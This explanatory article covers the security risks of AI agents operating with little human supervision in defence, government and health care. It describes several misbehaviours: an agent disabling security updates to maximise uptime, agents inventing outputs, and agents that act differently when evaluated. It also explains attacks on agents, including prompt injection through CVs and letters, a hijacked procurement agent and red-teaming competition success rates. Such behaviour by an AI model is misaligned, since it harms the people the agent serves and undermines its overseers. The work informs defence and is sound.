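# Security risks of AI systems operating with little human supervision inside military, government and health systems

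## What these systems are and where they are used

Armed forces, public agencies and health services have begun to use AI systems for consequential work with sensitive data, such as sorting secret documents, proposing targets and writing prescriptions. Some of these systems act before a person has reviewed the action. Computer security specialists study how someone could break into or misuse these systems, and how the systems might fail on their own. Lawyers and philosophers ask who must explain the outcome and bear the consequences when a system harms someone.

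### From language model to agent

Most of the newer systems are built around a language model, a large mathematical function that takes in text and estimates which piece of text should come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers adjust the weights during training until the model predicts enormous quantities of existing writing well, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. On its own, a model only produces text, so it can draft an email but cannot send one.

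An AI agent is a model connected to tools, data and memory so that it can carry out a task in several steps by itself. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, a commentary on military agents, Nichols (2026) likewise distinguishes the model, which is a set of learned numbers, from an agent, which is a model with tools, memory and planning loops added.

A clinic might ask an AI agent to book follow-up appointments for everyone with an abnormal blood test. Software passes this request to the model with a list of available tools, such as a search of laboratory results and a booking form. The model writes a request for the search, and ordinary software runs it and adds the results to the text the model reads next. The model then writes a booking request, the software carries it out, and the cycle repeats until the model writes that the job is finished. Memory is a store of notes that the software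 feeds back to the model later, so that a task can run over days. *The Rise of AI Agents*, a study by the R Street Institute, a US think tank, divides such a system into perception (taking in data), reasoning, action and memory. It also notes that there is no single accepted definition of an agent, so official counts of agents may depend on the definition used.

The model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so it can treat a sentence in an incoming email as a command. An attack that exploits this is called prompt injection.

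The damage a mistaken or hijacked agent can do depends largely on its privileges, meaning its permissions to read, change or trigger something in a computer system. An agent that misreads a discharge letter may produce a bad summary, but if it can also edit medication lists, the same mistake can change what a patient takes. In joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom treat privileges as the direct measure of the risk an agent can introduce, and warn that organisations often grant them too broadly at the design stage. One of their examples is a calendar assistant that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

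### Degrees of supervision

Engineers and military planners describe human supervision by where the person is relative to the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. In a hospital, an agent might draft a change to a patient's dose, which takes effect only after a physician signs it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt it. An air-defence unit might let its software select and engage incoming missiles while an operator follows the screen, ready to halt the firing. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the system's actions or watches it run. A benefits office might run an agent overnight that compares claimants' declared earnings with tax records and suspends payments where the two disagree. If the agent makes an error, the first person to notice may be the claimant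 whose payment was suspended.

These labels describe a person's position in a process but not how much time and attention that person has. An operator who can in principle stop an engagement may have only a few seconds to understand it. A physician who signs hundreds of drafts a day may come to accept them too readily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported that objection from a hearing in Washington that September.

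The labels also fit poorly with the common arrangement in which a person reviews decisions some time after they take effect. Such review can improve later decisions and sometimes reverse earlier ones. An office can restore a suspended payment, although the recipient goes without the money in the meantime, but nobody can recall an interceptor after launch. For security purposes, a system has "little" supervision when most of its actions take effect before any person has reviewed them. This includes systems whose decisions are reviewed only afterwards, however thorough the review.

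### Attack, error and overreach

Outsiders can cause harm through an agent. In one scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre guidance, an organisation lets an agent handle procurement and gives it wide access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges, which are enough to alter contracts and approve payments. Security specialists call an agent in this position a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program tricked into using its authority for someone else. The audit log looks normal because the trusted agent performed every action in it.

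Harm can also start with a mistake by an agent that is trying to do what it was asked. It might misread a photograph, or invent a laboratory value that a second agent then treats as fact.

Overreach occurs when an agent pursues its task by means that nobody authorised. The same guidance gives a hypothetical example in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require a restart. This achieves the stated goal but leaves the system vulnerable to intruders.

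The second and third of these are treated here as security risks, although the field grew up around adversaries, because all three causes do harm through the agent's privileges. If an agent can delete firewall logs, a criminal, a misreading or an overzealous clean-up could each lead to their deletion, and investigators would be missing the same evidence. The remedies also overlap, since an agent without permission to delete logs cannot delete them for any reason. The causes can also contribute to one another, as the uptime example shows.

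Security engineers sort the resulting damage into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information, and a leaked psychiatric record violates it. Integrity means that data and software stay accurate and that nobody alters them without permission, so a wrongly altered dose is a loss of integrity. Availability means that the system works when people need it, which is not the case when a records system freezes during a night shift. The joint guidance includes a hypothetical scenario in which a group of agents loses all three at once. A small coordination flaw makes the agents pass unclear subtasks back and forth until they strain the system's resources. Some agents begin to invent outputs, which others accept, and in that state one of them selects a malicious outside tool. No single bug accounts for the result, and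 in a case like this an investigator may struggle to say whether an attack or an error came first.

### Military and civilian deployments

The largest deployment for which figures are public is the US Defense Department's. In March 2025 the department contracted with Scale AI to bring agents into military planning, including war-gaming and campaign development. The R Street Institute study calls this the department's "first foray" of the kind. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, which gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. Early uses included back-office work. At the end of August 2026 the department added ChatGPT and Grok. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described the rollout as pushing AI deeper into everyday military work.

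More than half of the department's personnel have used GenAI.mil, but officials have given different figures. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reported that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said on 22 September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform. He also said that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day, up from roughly 80,000 users of any generative AI in early 2025. Two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the higher figure in its title, which came from another senior official. Users in one week cannot exceed total users to date, so the two officials must have counted different things or at different times.

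Counts of agents vary even more. A senior official said in April 2026 that staff had built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, puts the total at more than half a million, with over 40,000 in the first week. Google sells the tool used to build these agents, many of which may be little more than saved instructions. None of these totals separates agents that edit meeting notes from those that can alter a logistics database, the distinction that would matter for security.

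Two narrower projects come closer to decisions with serious consequences. One uses software agents for targeting. Tucker (2026) reported on it on 28 June 2026 in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, and noted continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents. A commander still chooses among the options, at least formally. But if options arrive in seconds, checking the intelligence behind each one soon becomes the slowest step, and the one under most pressure.

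The other project is an Air Force system for classifying information, called the Automated Classification Management Environment. On 5 October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of it, to start within six months. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026), a successful trial would make the system the department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions, the first decisions on whether information is secret and at what level. Specially designated officials have historically made those decisions. An Air Force notice from August described high error rates, frequent over-classification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages.

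Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce mislabelling but could also produce mistakes faster. He described two kinds of error. A classification that is too low may expose a plan to an adversary, a loss of confidentiality, while one that is too high can keep information from an ally who needs it, in practice a loss of availability. He also said an adversary may be able to assemble a secret from many declassified fragments that are each harmless alone. A system that judges documents one at a time could therefore classify each one correctly and still reveal the secret.

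Much less is public about agents inside civilian agencies, in the United States or elsewhere. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners wrote their guidance partly for governments, and they say that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. But their examples (the procurement agent, a support desk, a program that installs software patches) are hypothetical, so they do not show how many agencies use such systems or what permissions the systems have.

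Official secrecy also hides much of the military use. The Pentagon did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which models the classification trial will use, or whether it had concerns about using AI on sensitive material. Mazol said the department will also put frontier models, the most capable ones available, on its secret and top-secret networks and into special access programmes, which have even tighter restrictions. Outsiders will learn what agents do there, and what goes wrong, only through official releases or leaks. Public user counts therefore show the scale of adoption but are a poor guide to exposure, since the deployments with the most at stake are the least likely to be included.

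### Supervision that loosens: Utah's prescribing pilot

More information is public about health care, because the US state of Utah publishes the terms on which it lets AI systems prescribe. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend or adjust a state rule for one company and one product for a limited time, if the agency that regulates the field also agrees. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot under this scheme in which an app issues initial prescriptions for acne. The company says this is the first such authorisation by a US state regulator.

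An adult user verifies their identity, gives consent, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, where appropriate, a prescription. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the app may treat only mild acne and prescribe only from a list of pre-approved creams and other topical medicines. Physicians' involvement decreases in stages, according to the company's account as reported in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

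| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it | Four weeks |
| Two | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case after the app has issued the prescription, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| Three | Beyond that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect | None given |

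To advance to the next stage, the company must get written approval from the state and meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. Counting the minimum length of each stage from the October announcement, the third stage cannot start before late December 2026.

Stage one puts two people in the loop. The important change comes at stage two, when a patient may have used a medicine for several days before a physician looks at the case. Review then discovers bad prescriptions instead of preventing them, though supervision may feel much the same to the company and the regulator because someone still reviews every case. *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (Vohnoutka, 2026) reports that the app sends its prescriptions to pharmacies, so a pharmacist still handles each one. Utah requires companies to give pharmacists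 a direct line to a licensed professional. A pharmacist can query an odd order, though probably not a mistaken diagnosis.

The 95% agreement target allows five disagreements in every 100 prescriptions. The physicians also judge a prescription that the app has already written, which may make them more likely to agree than if they had started from the patient. Finding no serious harm among 100 patients would not rule out a true rate of 3%, because at that rate 100 patients would still pass without an event about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With 500 patients, the corresponding rate falls to about 0.6%. The uncertainty left by a 100-patient test is probably tolerable for acne creams, but the same design would need far more patients for a blood thinner.

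Sampling has a similar limit. Suppose that in stage three the app issues 200 prescriptions a month and a fault affects two of them. A random 10% sample would include at least one of those two in roughly one month out of five. Side effects and escalations trigger their own reviews, so the faults most likely to last are those that cause neither, such as an ineffective treatment or a missed diagnosis that the patient never reports. The app still issues each prescription under the licence of a named physician, who by this stage may never have seen it.

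In Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, an AI system must pass a test before the state loosens human supervision. The pilot began in October 2025 and allows the system only to renew existing prescriptions; Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* counted 191 eligible drugs. Six months in, physicians were still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), a reply to the state medical board's concerns about oversight. The state has since tightened the test, which originally required 250 filled prescriptions in total and now requires 250 for each group of medicines.

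The Nolla pilot's security requirements are separate from its targets for loosening supervision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a twelve-month contract with the company, requires reasonable protection against data leaks, checks on the integrity of software and information, and enough server capacity to keep the data systems continuously available. Under the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, an applicant must also supply a demonstration version before signing, so that officials can "red-team" it, or attack it as an adversary would. The two targets for loosening supervision that ABC News named measure the app's record with ordinary patients. A person who had learned to fool the questionnaire or the face scan could pass through all three stages without changing either figure.

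## Threat analyses of unsupervised AI systems

Security specialists use threat analyses to study what a determined attacker could make a system do. A trial on ordinary patients, like the one that loosens supervision in Utah, does not show this. The specialists list the points at which someone could influence the system, work out what could follow from each, and recommend controls. They can do this before anyone has attacked the system, so threat analyses are usually the first evidence available.

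### The five-country guidance

The broadest official example is *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, joint guidance on agents that the Australian Cyber Security Centre published with its partners. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced it on 1 May 2026. Six agencies from five countries wrote it, including CISA and the National Security Agency from the United States. They sort the risks into five classes.

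Privilege risks arise when an agent holds more permissions than its task needs, or when someone steals its identity. Agents identify themselves to other software with secret keys. If several agents share one key, or the key never changes, a thief can pose as any of them, and software that detects abnormal behaviour has nothing to flag.

Design and configuration risks come from choices people make before the agent starts work. In the agencies' example, an organisation connects a customer-support agent to an outside scheduling component without reviewing the component's permissions. The software checks permissions once, at start-up, and reuses the result. An attacker who takes over the component can therefore reach account functions that should require a fresh check each time, and can then move to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

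Behaviour risks concern what an agent does with its permissions. They include an agent disabling security updates to maximise uptime, as well as deliberate manipulation. In one scenario, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs in a single request. The agent does both, although the insider is not authorised to give such orders. The agencies add that some agents behave differently when they are being evaluated, which makes a clean test result less reassuring.

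Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside data. An agent chooses tools partly by their descriptions, and the agencies note that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. An attacker can exploit this by publishing a malicious tool whose name resembles a trusted tool's.

Unsupervised AI systems pose accountability risks because it is hard to reconstruct what happened. When several agents share the work of approving a payment, each may log only its own part. The same request can also produce different actions on different runs, so investigators who rerun it may not see the failure again.

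### The procurement agent, step by step

The agencies file the procurement scenario under privilege, though it draws on at least three of the classes. In full it runs as follows.

1. An organisation gives an agent the job of approving purchases and corresponding with suppliers. To reduce friction, it grants the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts.
2. Staff assess these permissions once, when the agent goes live.
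3. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs without checking them.
4. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses.
5. Through that tool the attacker sends the agent carefully built requests, which it carries out with its own authority. The attacker can now modify contracts and approve payments.
6. The logs show a trusted agent performing permitted actions. No alert goes off, and the organisation discovers the fraud late.

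The attacker does not have to break into the financial system, because the agent is already authorized to approve payments. The system checks the agent's permissions but not whom the agent is acting for, which makes the agent a confused deputy. This problem predates AI, and in conventional software a programmer can often solve it by making the deputy pass on the requester's identity, so that the financial system checks the requester's permissions instead.

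Several of the agencies' recommendations would interrupt the sequence. Narrower permissions at the first step would limit what the attacker gains at the fifth. Checking authorisation at every request would catch permissions that have become too broad since launch. The agencies also want a person to approve any action where an error could do serious harm, and a purchasing officer might well question a changed bank account. But the organisation in the scenario adopted the agent partly to avoid the delay of human approval.

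### Low-risk advice and actual use

The agencies advise organisations to limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing, since eliminating it may be safer than automating it. Until standards and testing methods mature, they want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

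The document does not apply its low-risk limit consistently. It opens by noting that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in defence and infrastructure. It later recommends that high-stakes actions require human approval as well as agreement among several agents, though an organisation that followed the main advice would have no such actions to approve. The agencies probably expected many readers to exceed the limit.

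Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reported that staff had built roughly 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by mid-April, less than five weeks after the tool for making them became available. By then, the agents had run in 1.1 million sessions.

The number of sessions indicates exposure better than the number of agents. A session is one use of one agent by one person, and in April there were about 180,000 a week, or fewer than two per agent. Many of the popular agents draft routine staff papers that a person is supposed to review before submitting, which is close to what the agencies advised. However, the unclassified material that the platform is authorised to handle can still be sensitive, and some agents analyse financial data or official strategy documents.

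Army Cyber Command has departed further from the advice. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that AI agents were working inside the Army's part of the Defense Department network (*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, 2026). The agents first train in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Human operators then check their work on the network and retrain them before each new task. The command plans to reduce the guardrails gradually as the agents improve.

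The joint guidance recommends this kind of gradual release, but defending a military network is not a low-risk task. Eubank said that so far none of the agents had "strayed". He also said the command treats each agent like a human operator. The agencies caution against this approach, writing that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents.

The evidence is thinner in health care. GovExec (2026), a news outlet covering the US government, counted 445 AI uses that federal agencies had labelled "high-impact". The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, accounted for 215 of them, including one that summarises clinical data. The agencies' inventories cover all kinds of AI, so they show that AI is used in sensitive work but not how many of the systems can act by themselves.

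Defence officials argue for moving faster than the guidance allows. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, told a symposium that the department is in a race and cannot wait the five to ten years it once took to field something new. An adversary with faster tools could seriously harm a military that waited. The argument is strongest for network defence, where attackers already use agents, and much weaker for staff paperwork, where a few months' delay would do little harm. It also supports deploying agents early more than giving them broad privileges, since an agent can enter service quickly with narrow ones.

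### Why prompt injection is hard to remove

An AI agent that reads a hostile document may start following instructions in it, which a human analyst normally would not do. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, comparing the problem with SQL injection, a much older weakness in databases.

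Many databases take commands from programs in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a command into a field on a web page, such as the box for a surname. A badly written program pastes the fragment into its own command, and the database runs the result. Programmers now prevent this by sending the surname separately from the command and marking it as a value, so the database never treats what was typed in the box as a command.

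Language models don't separate instructions from data, since both reach them in a single stream of text. Developers can label a passage as data, but the label is just more text in the same stream. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply.

Developers can make prompt injection less likely to succeed by training a model to rank their instructions above anything in a document, or by marking outside text more clearly. Filters that block known attack phrases are weaker, because an attacker can endlessly rephrase the same instruction. David C thinks it quite possible that programmers will never eliminate prompt injection the way they eliminated SQL injection, and calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

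This is a forecast, and someone may yet design a model that separates instructions from data. Whether or not that happens, if some attacks on current models will get through, the safety of the system depends on what ordinary software allows the model to do afterwards. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can use. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong technology where an organisation could not tolerate that. The advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks follows from the same reasoning.

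### Private data, untrusted text and the power to act

Prompt injection is especially dangerous when an AI system combines three ordinary features: access to private data, exposure to text that outsiders can write, and the ability to act outside the conversation.

A hospital agent that handles referrals might read letters from other clinics, look up the patients' records and reply. A letter containing a planted instruction could make it send another patient's record to the letter's writer. The agent could not leak records this way if it had no access to them or could not send anything. If it read only text written by hospital staff, outsiders could not plant the instruction, but a malicious staff member still could.

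Removing one of the three features prevents a leak, but not every kind of harm. An agent with no access to private records could still cancel appointments on a stranger's instruction, because that takes only untrusted text and the power to act. Even an agent that only summarises letters for a doctor could produce a false summary, and the doctor might act on it.

David C endorses a rule that came from an online discussion between two software developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A member of the public cannot open other people's tax files, so an agent reading that person's letter should not be able to open them either. Ordinary software would enforce the limit, so it would hold even if the model were fooled.

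The rule is burdensome for public bodies because they want agents to read and act on material from outsiders, such as benefit claims, hospital referrals and contractors' invoices. Applied strictly, it would limit many of these agents to sorting and drafting, with a person taking the consequential step. An agency that wants more automation has to accept some risk of prompt injection or limit each agent to actions that are easy to undo.

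### How trust between agents spreads a compromise

Splitting the work among several agents does not solve the problem unless software tracks where text originally came from. One agent with few privileges could read the outside mail and write summaries, and another could act on the summaries without ever seeing the mail. But the second agent's model still reads each summary in the same stream as its instructions. If a planted instruction survives the summarising, it now comes from a trusted agent, and without a record of its origin the rule about dropping privileges fails.

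The five countries' agencies recommend that agents authenticate every message they exchange. This stops an attacker from forging messages, but it cannot show that a message's contents are safe, because messages from a hijacked agent still pass authentication. A better defence against hijacked agents is to let agents exchange only fixed forms, containing for example a date, a patient number and one of six permitted requests, with no field where an attacker could insert a sentence. This restriction makes the agents less flexible, and flexibility is much of the reason for using language models.

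The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, raised the same concern with the US standards agency in March 2026. FDD's *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argues that among connected agents "a single compromise does not stay contained" and spreads faster than people can interrupt it. This is not always true, because barriers between groups of agents can contain a compromise. FDD argues more persuasively that most agent failures are failures of authority, in which someone permitted an agent to do what it should never have been able to do.

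It also includes one of the few counts in this literature. In February 2026 the security firm Koi examined about 10,700 add-on skills in ClawHub, a public marketplace for agents, and found that 824 of them, nearly 8%, were malicious. The count does not show how many people installed those skills, or whether any government agent did.

### A worked example of daily risk

Even a small chance of harm per document adds up when an agent reads many of them. If an agent processes 200 documents a day and each has a 0.5% chance of triggering a harmful action, the agent will take an average of one harmful action a day. These numbers are hypothetical, but experiments have measured attack rates for particular systems.

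Let *p* be the chance that one document causes harm and *n* the number of documents. The chance that a single document causes no harm is 1 − *p*. If the documents are independent, the chance that none of them does is that figure multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one harmful action is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.005 and *n* = 200, P is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a reviewer checks a share *r* of the actions before they take effect and catches a share *c* of the harmful ones among them, *p* falls to *p*(1 − *rc*). The table uses an assumed *c* of 80%.

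| Review before the action takes effect | Harm per document | At least one harmful action in a day | Average harmful actions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 63% | 1.0 |
| Every action | 0.1% | 18% | 0.2 |
| A random 5% | 0.48% | 62% | 0.96 |

Random sampling prevents little harm, because 190 of the 200 actions go ahead unseen, though managers can still use samples to detect over several months that something is wrong. Review after the event, as in the second stage of Utah's acne pilot, leaves the 63% chance of at least one harmful action unchanged but may shorten the harm. Reviewing every action beforehand greatly reduces that chance, but over a five-day week it still reaches 63%.

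Human review also takes a lot of staff time. At three minutes each, 200 documents take ten hours to check, which is more than one person's working day. In October 2026, an IT official at the US Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). An office with too few staff to process its documents will not easily find staff to check an agent's work on them, and a reviewer in a hurry may catch far fewer than 80%.

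The formula holds only if the documents are independent, so that harm from one does not affect the chance of harm from the next. They often aren't, even without an attacker. Suppose the 200 documents arrive in ten batches of 20 near-identical forms, and a fault affects either a whole batch or none of it. If each batch has a 0.5% chance of a fault, the chance of any harm in a day falls to about 5%. The average number of harmful actions per day stays the same, but a day with any harm now has at least 20 of them.

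A persistent attacker breaks the assumption more thoroughly, because each failure helps in choosing the next attempt. If the attacker finds, after weeks of trying, a text that works half the time, there is a 94% chance (1 − 0.5⁴) that at least one of four more documents containing it will succeed, whatever the average rate was for ordinary mail. The reviewer's 80% is no more reliable, because a text that looks harmless enough to get past a reviewer once will probably do so again. However, David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so an organisation that logs failed requests to its tools may notice these attempts before one works.

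### The speed of unattended attackers

Attackers have also begun to run agents without supervision, and two intrusions from July 2026 show how fast such agents can work. For *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026), Hunt.io and Bob Diachenko examined files that an intruder had left exposed on a server. They found logs of an agent exploring the finance ministry's network with its requests for human approval switched off. They concluded that the intruder had compromised several systems, but found no evidence that data had left the network. The ministry has not acknowledged the incident, according to The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*. In Taiwan, the Israeli security company Dream recovered the working files of a larger operation against the government. According to Dream's figures, reported in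 SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), up to eight agents at a time mapped 21 connected systems, broke into 85 staff accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records in twelve waves over about four days.

Dream dates those waves to early July, and Taiwan's digital ministry began issuing warnings on 20 July, so the theft was probably over before the first alert. A weekly review would also have come too late. It is less certain how much the agents did alone. Dream called the attack "near-autonomous", but CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first 'near-autonomous' AI attack on government target in Taiwan* also quotes the company as saying that such a system needs careful human preparation. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that the ministry described a mixture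 of manual work and help from agents. It adds that Dream declined to share its data, so the company is the only source for the detailed figures. The cases are evidence that a human supervisor may have little time to act. They don't show how easily someone could hijack a government's own agent, because the agents in both countries belonged to the attackers.

### Possible and frequent

A threat analysis lists what could happen but gives little information about how often it does. All the scenarios in the five-country guidance are hypothetical, and the agencies acknowledge that knowledge of real threats to agents is still developing. Existing catalogues of attacks focus on language models, and industry reports focus on people misusing AI services, so both may miss some attacks specific to agents. The agencies also consider current tests of agents too sensitive to small changes in wording to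 support firm conclusions about a system's security.

Specialists know that they lack information about incidents. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field most needs. They ranked sharing information about incidents second in importance and permission frameworks for agents third. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services, but better incident data would be as useful to those companies' critics.

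Official reports have so far included few figures on incidents involving AI agents. In October 2026, US agencies published ten practices for handling incidents with rogue agents, including how to report them, but *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes the practices as voluntary. At the end of November, CISA disclosed that it had responded to "numerous" incidents in which attackers used AI agents against federal, state and local bodies and critical infrastructure. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected. Even a count of those incidents would not show how often the agents that governments run are attacked, because it would cover only attacks carried out with agents.

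An official deciding whether to let an agent read the public's letters unsupervised therefore has no good estimate of *p*, and the procurement scenario is equally plausible whether *p* is 0.5% or 0.005% per document. At the higher rate, an office handling 200 letters a day should expect a harmful action on most days. At the lower rate, the daily chance is about 1%, or two or three days with a harmful action in a working year.

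## Experiments that try to hijack AI agents

The chance that an attacker uses a letter to make an agent do harm is the chance that the letter contains an attack multiplied by the chance that the attack works. Few organisations know how many attacks they receive, but researchers can estimate how often attacks work by trying them on agents in a simulation, where a successful attack harms nobody.

### How a hijacking test works

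Testers build a simulated workplace, which might include an email account, a calendar and a bank account, and fill it with invented data. They give the agent a legitimate task, such as summarising the day's messages. They also plant text meant to make the agent carry out a different task for an attacker, and put it in material the agent will read. When the agent stops, a program checks whether it did the attacker's task, for example whether money left the simulated bank account.

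The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted. It applies only to the combination of model, tools and attackers tested, and can change a great deal when any of them changes.

The US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), demonstrated agent hijacking in January 2025. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes its tests in AgentDojo, a free framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, a messaging service and a bank. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

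The staff then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The success rate rose to 81%, whereas a test using only known attacks would have made the agent look fairly safe. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

CAISI also warned against relying on averages. The average success rate across five attack tasks was 57%, but the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The agent ran a malicious program more often than average and carried out the large file theft less often, though an organisation might reasonably worry more about the theft.

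### One attempt or many

A language model's output varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once may work on another try. When CAISI's staff tried each of the five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

If every attempt had the same independent 57% chance of working, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed. The measured figure is lower because the five tasks differed so much, and repeating an attack adds little if it nearly always works and nothing if it never does.

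Anthropic's tests of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, show the same pattern. The company published them in February 2026 in a system card, a developer's report on a model's testing. According to VentureBeat, a single hijacking attempt against an agent operating a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards, and the figure rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In a restricted programming environment, all 200 attempts failed.

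The success rate over repeated attempts is the better guide for a ministry with a public inbox, where an attacker can easily write again. A military command that accepts messages only from known senders and investigates odd ones is closer to the conditions behind the single-attempt rate.

### The public competitions

A few government testers cannot try everything that many attackers might. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, therefore runs competitions in which anyone can attack anonymised models for prize money.

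*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the competition held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models about 1.8 million times in 44 scenarios. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, and every model failed repeatedly. In one published example, a participant got a medical assistant to open and disclose another patient's records.

Some participants attacked through the conversation, as a malicious user would, and succeeded in 5.7% of sessions. Attacks hidden in outside data succeeded in 27.1%. For forbidden actions, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. The difference matters for unattended agents, which may read outside data all day without ever talking to a user.

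*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later competition that allowed only hidden attacks and made it harder for them to succeed. To score, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

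Much of the difference between these rates and the far higher 27.1% from the spring 2025 competition comes from how the rates were calculated. The 2025 paper divided successes by user sessions, while Dziemian and colleagues divided them by individual attempts. Counted per attempt, the overall rate was about 3.4% in 2025 and 3.2% in the later competition. This comparison is still rough because the 2025 total includes attacks through conversation.

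The secrecy requirement also lowers the later figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply revealed the attack in roughly half of those. The most robust models took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts. These higher rates, which count every harmful action whether or not the reply revealed it, are the relevant ones where nobody reads an agent's replies before its actions take effect.

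CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants hijacked every model at least once, and that successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Attacks that worked on strong models often worked on weaker ones too. When the researchers reran 44 selected attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. Attacks found on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest.

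### Figures for more recent models

Developers' own tests suggest that the best models have improved since then. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan. In programming tasks, attackers who could adapt their attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the system card.

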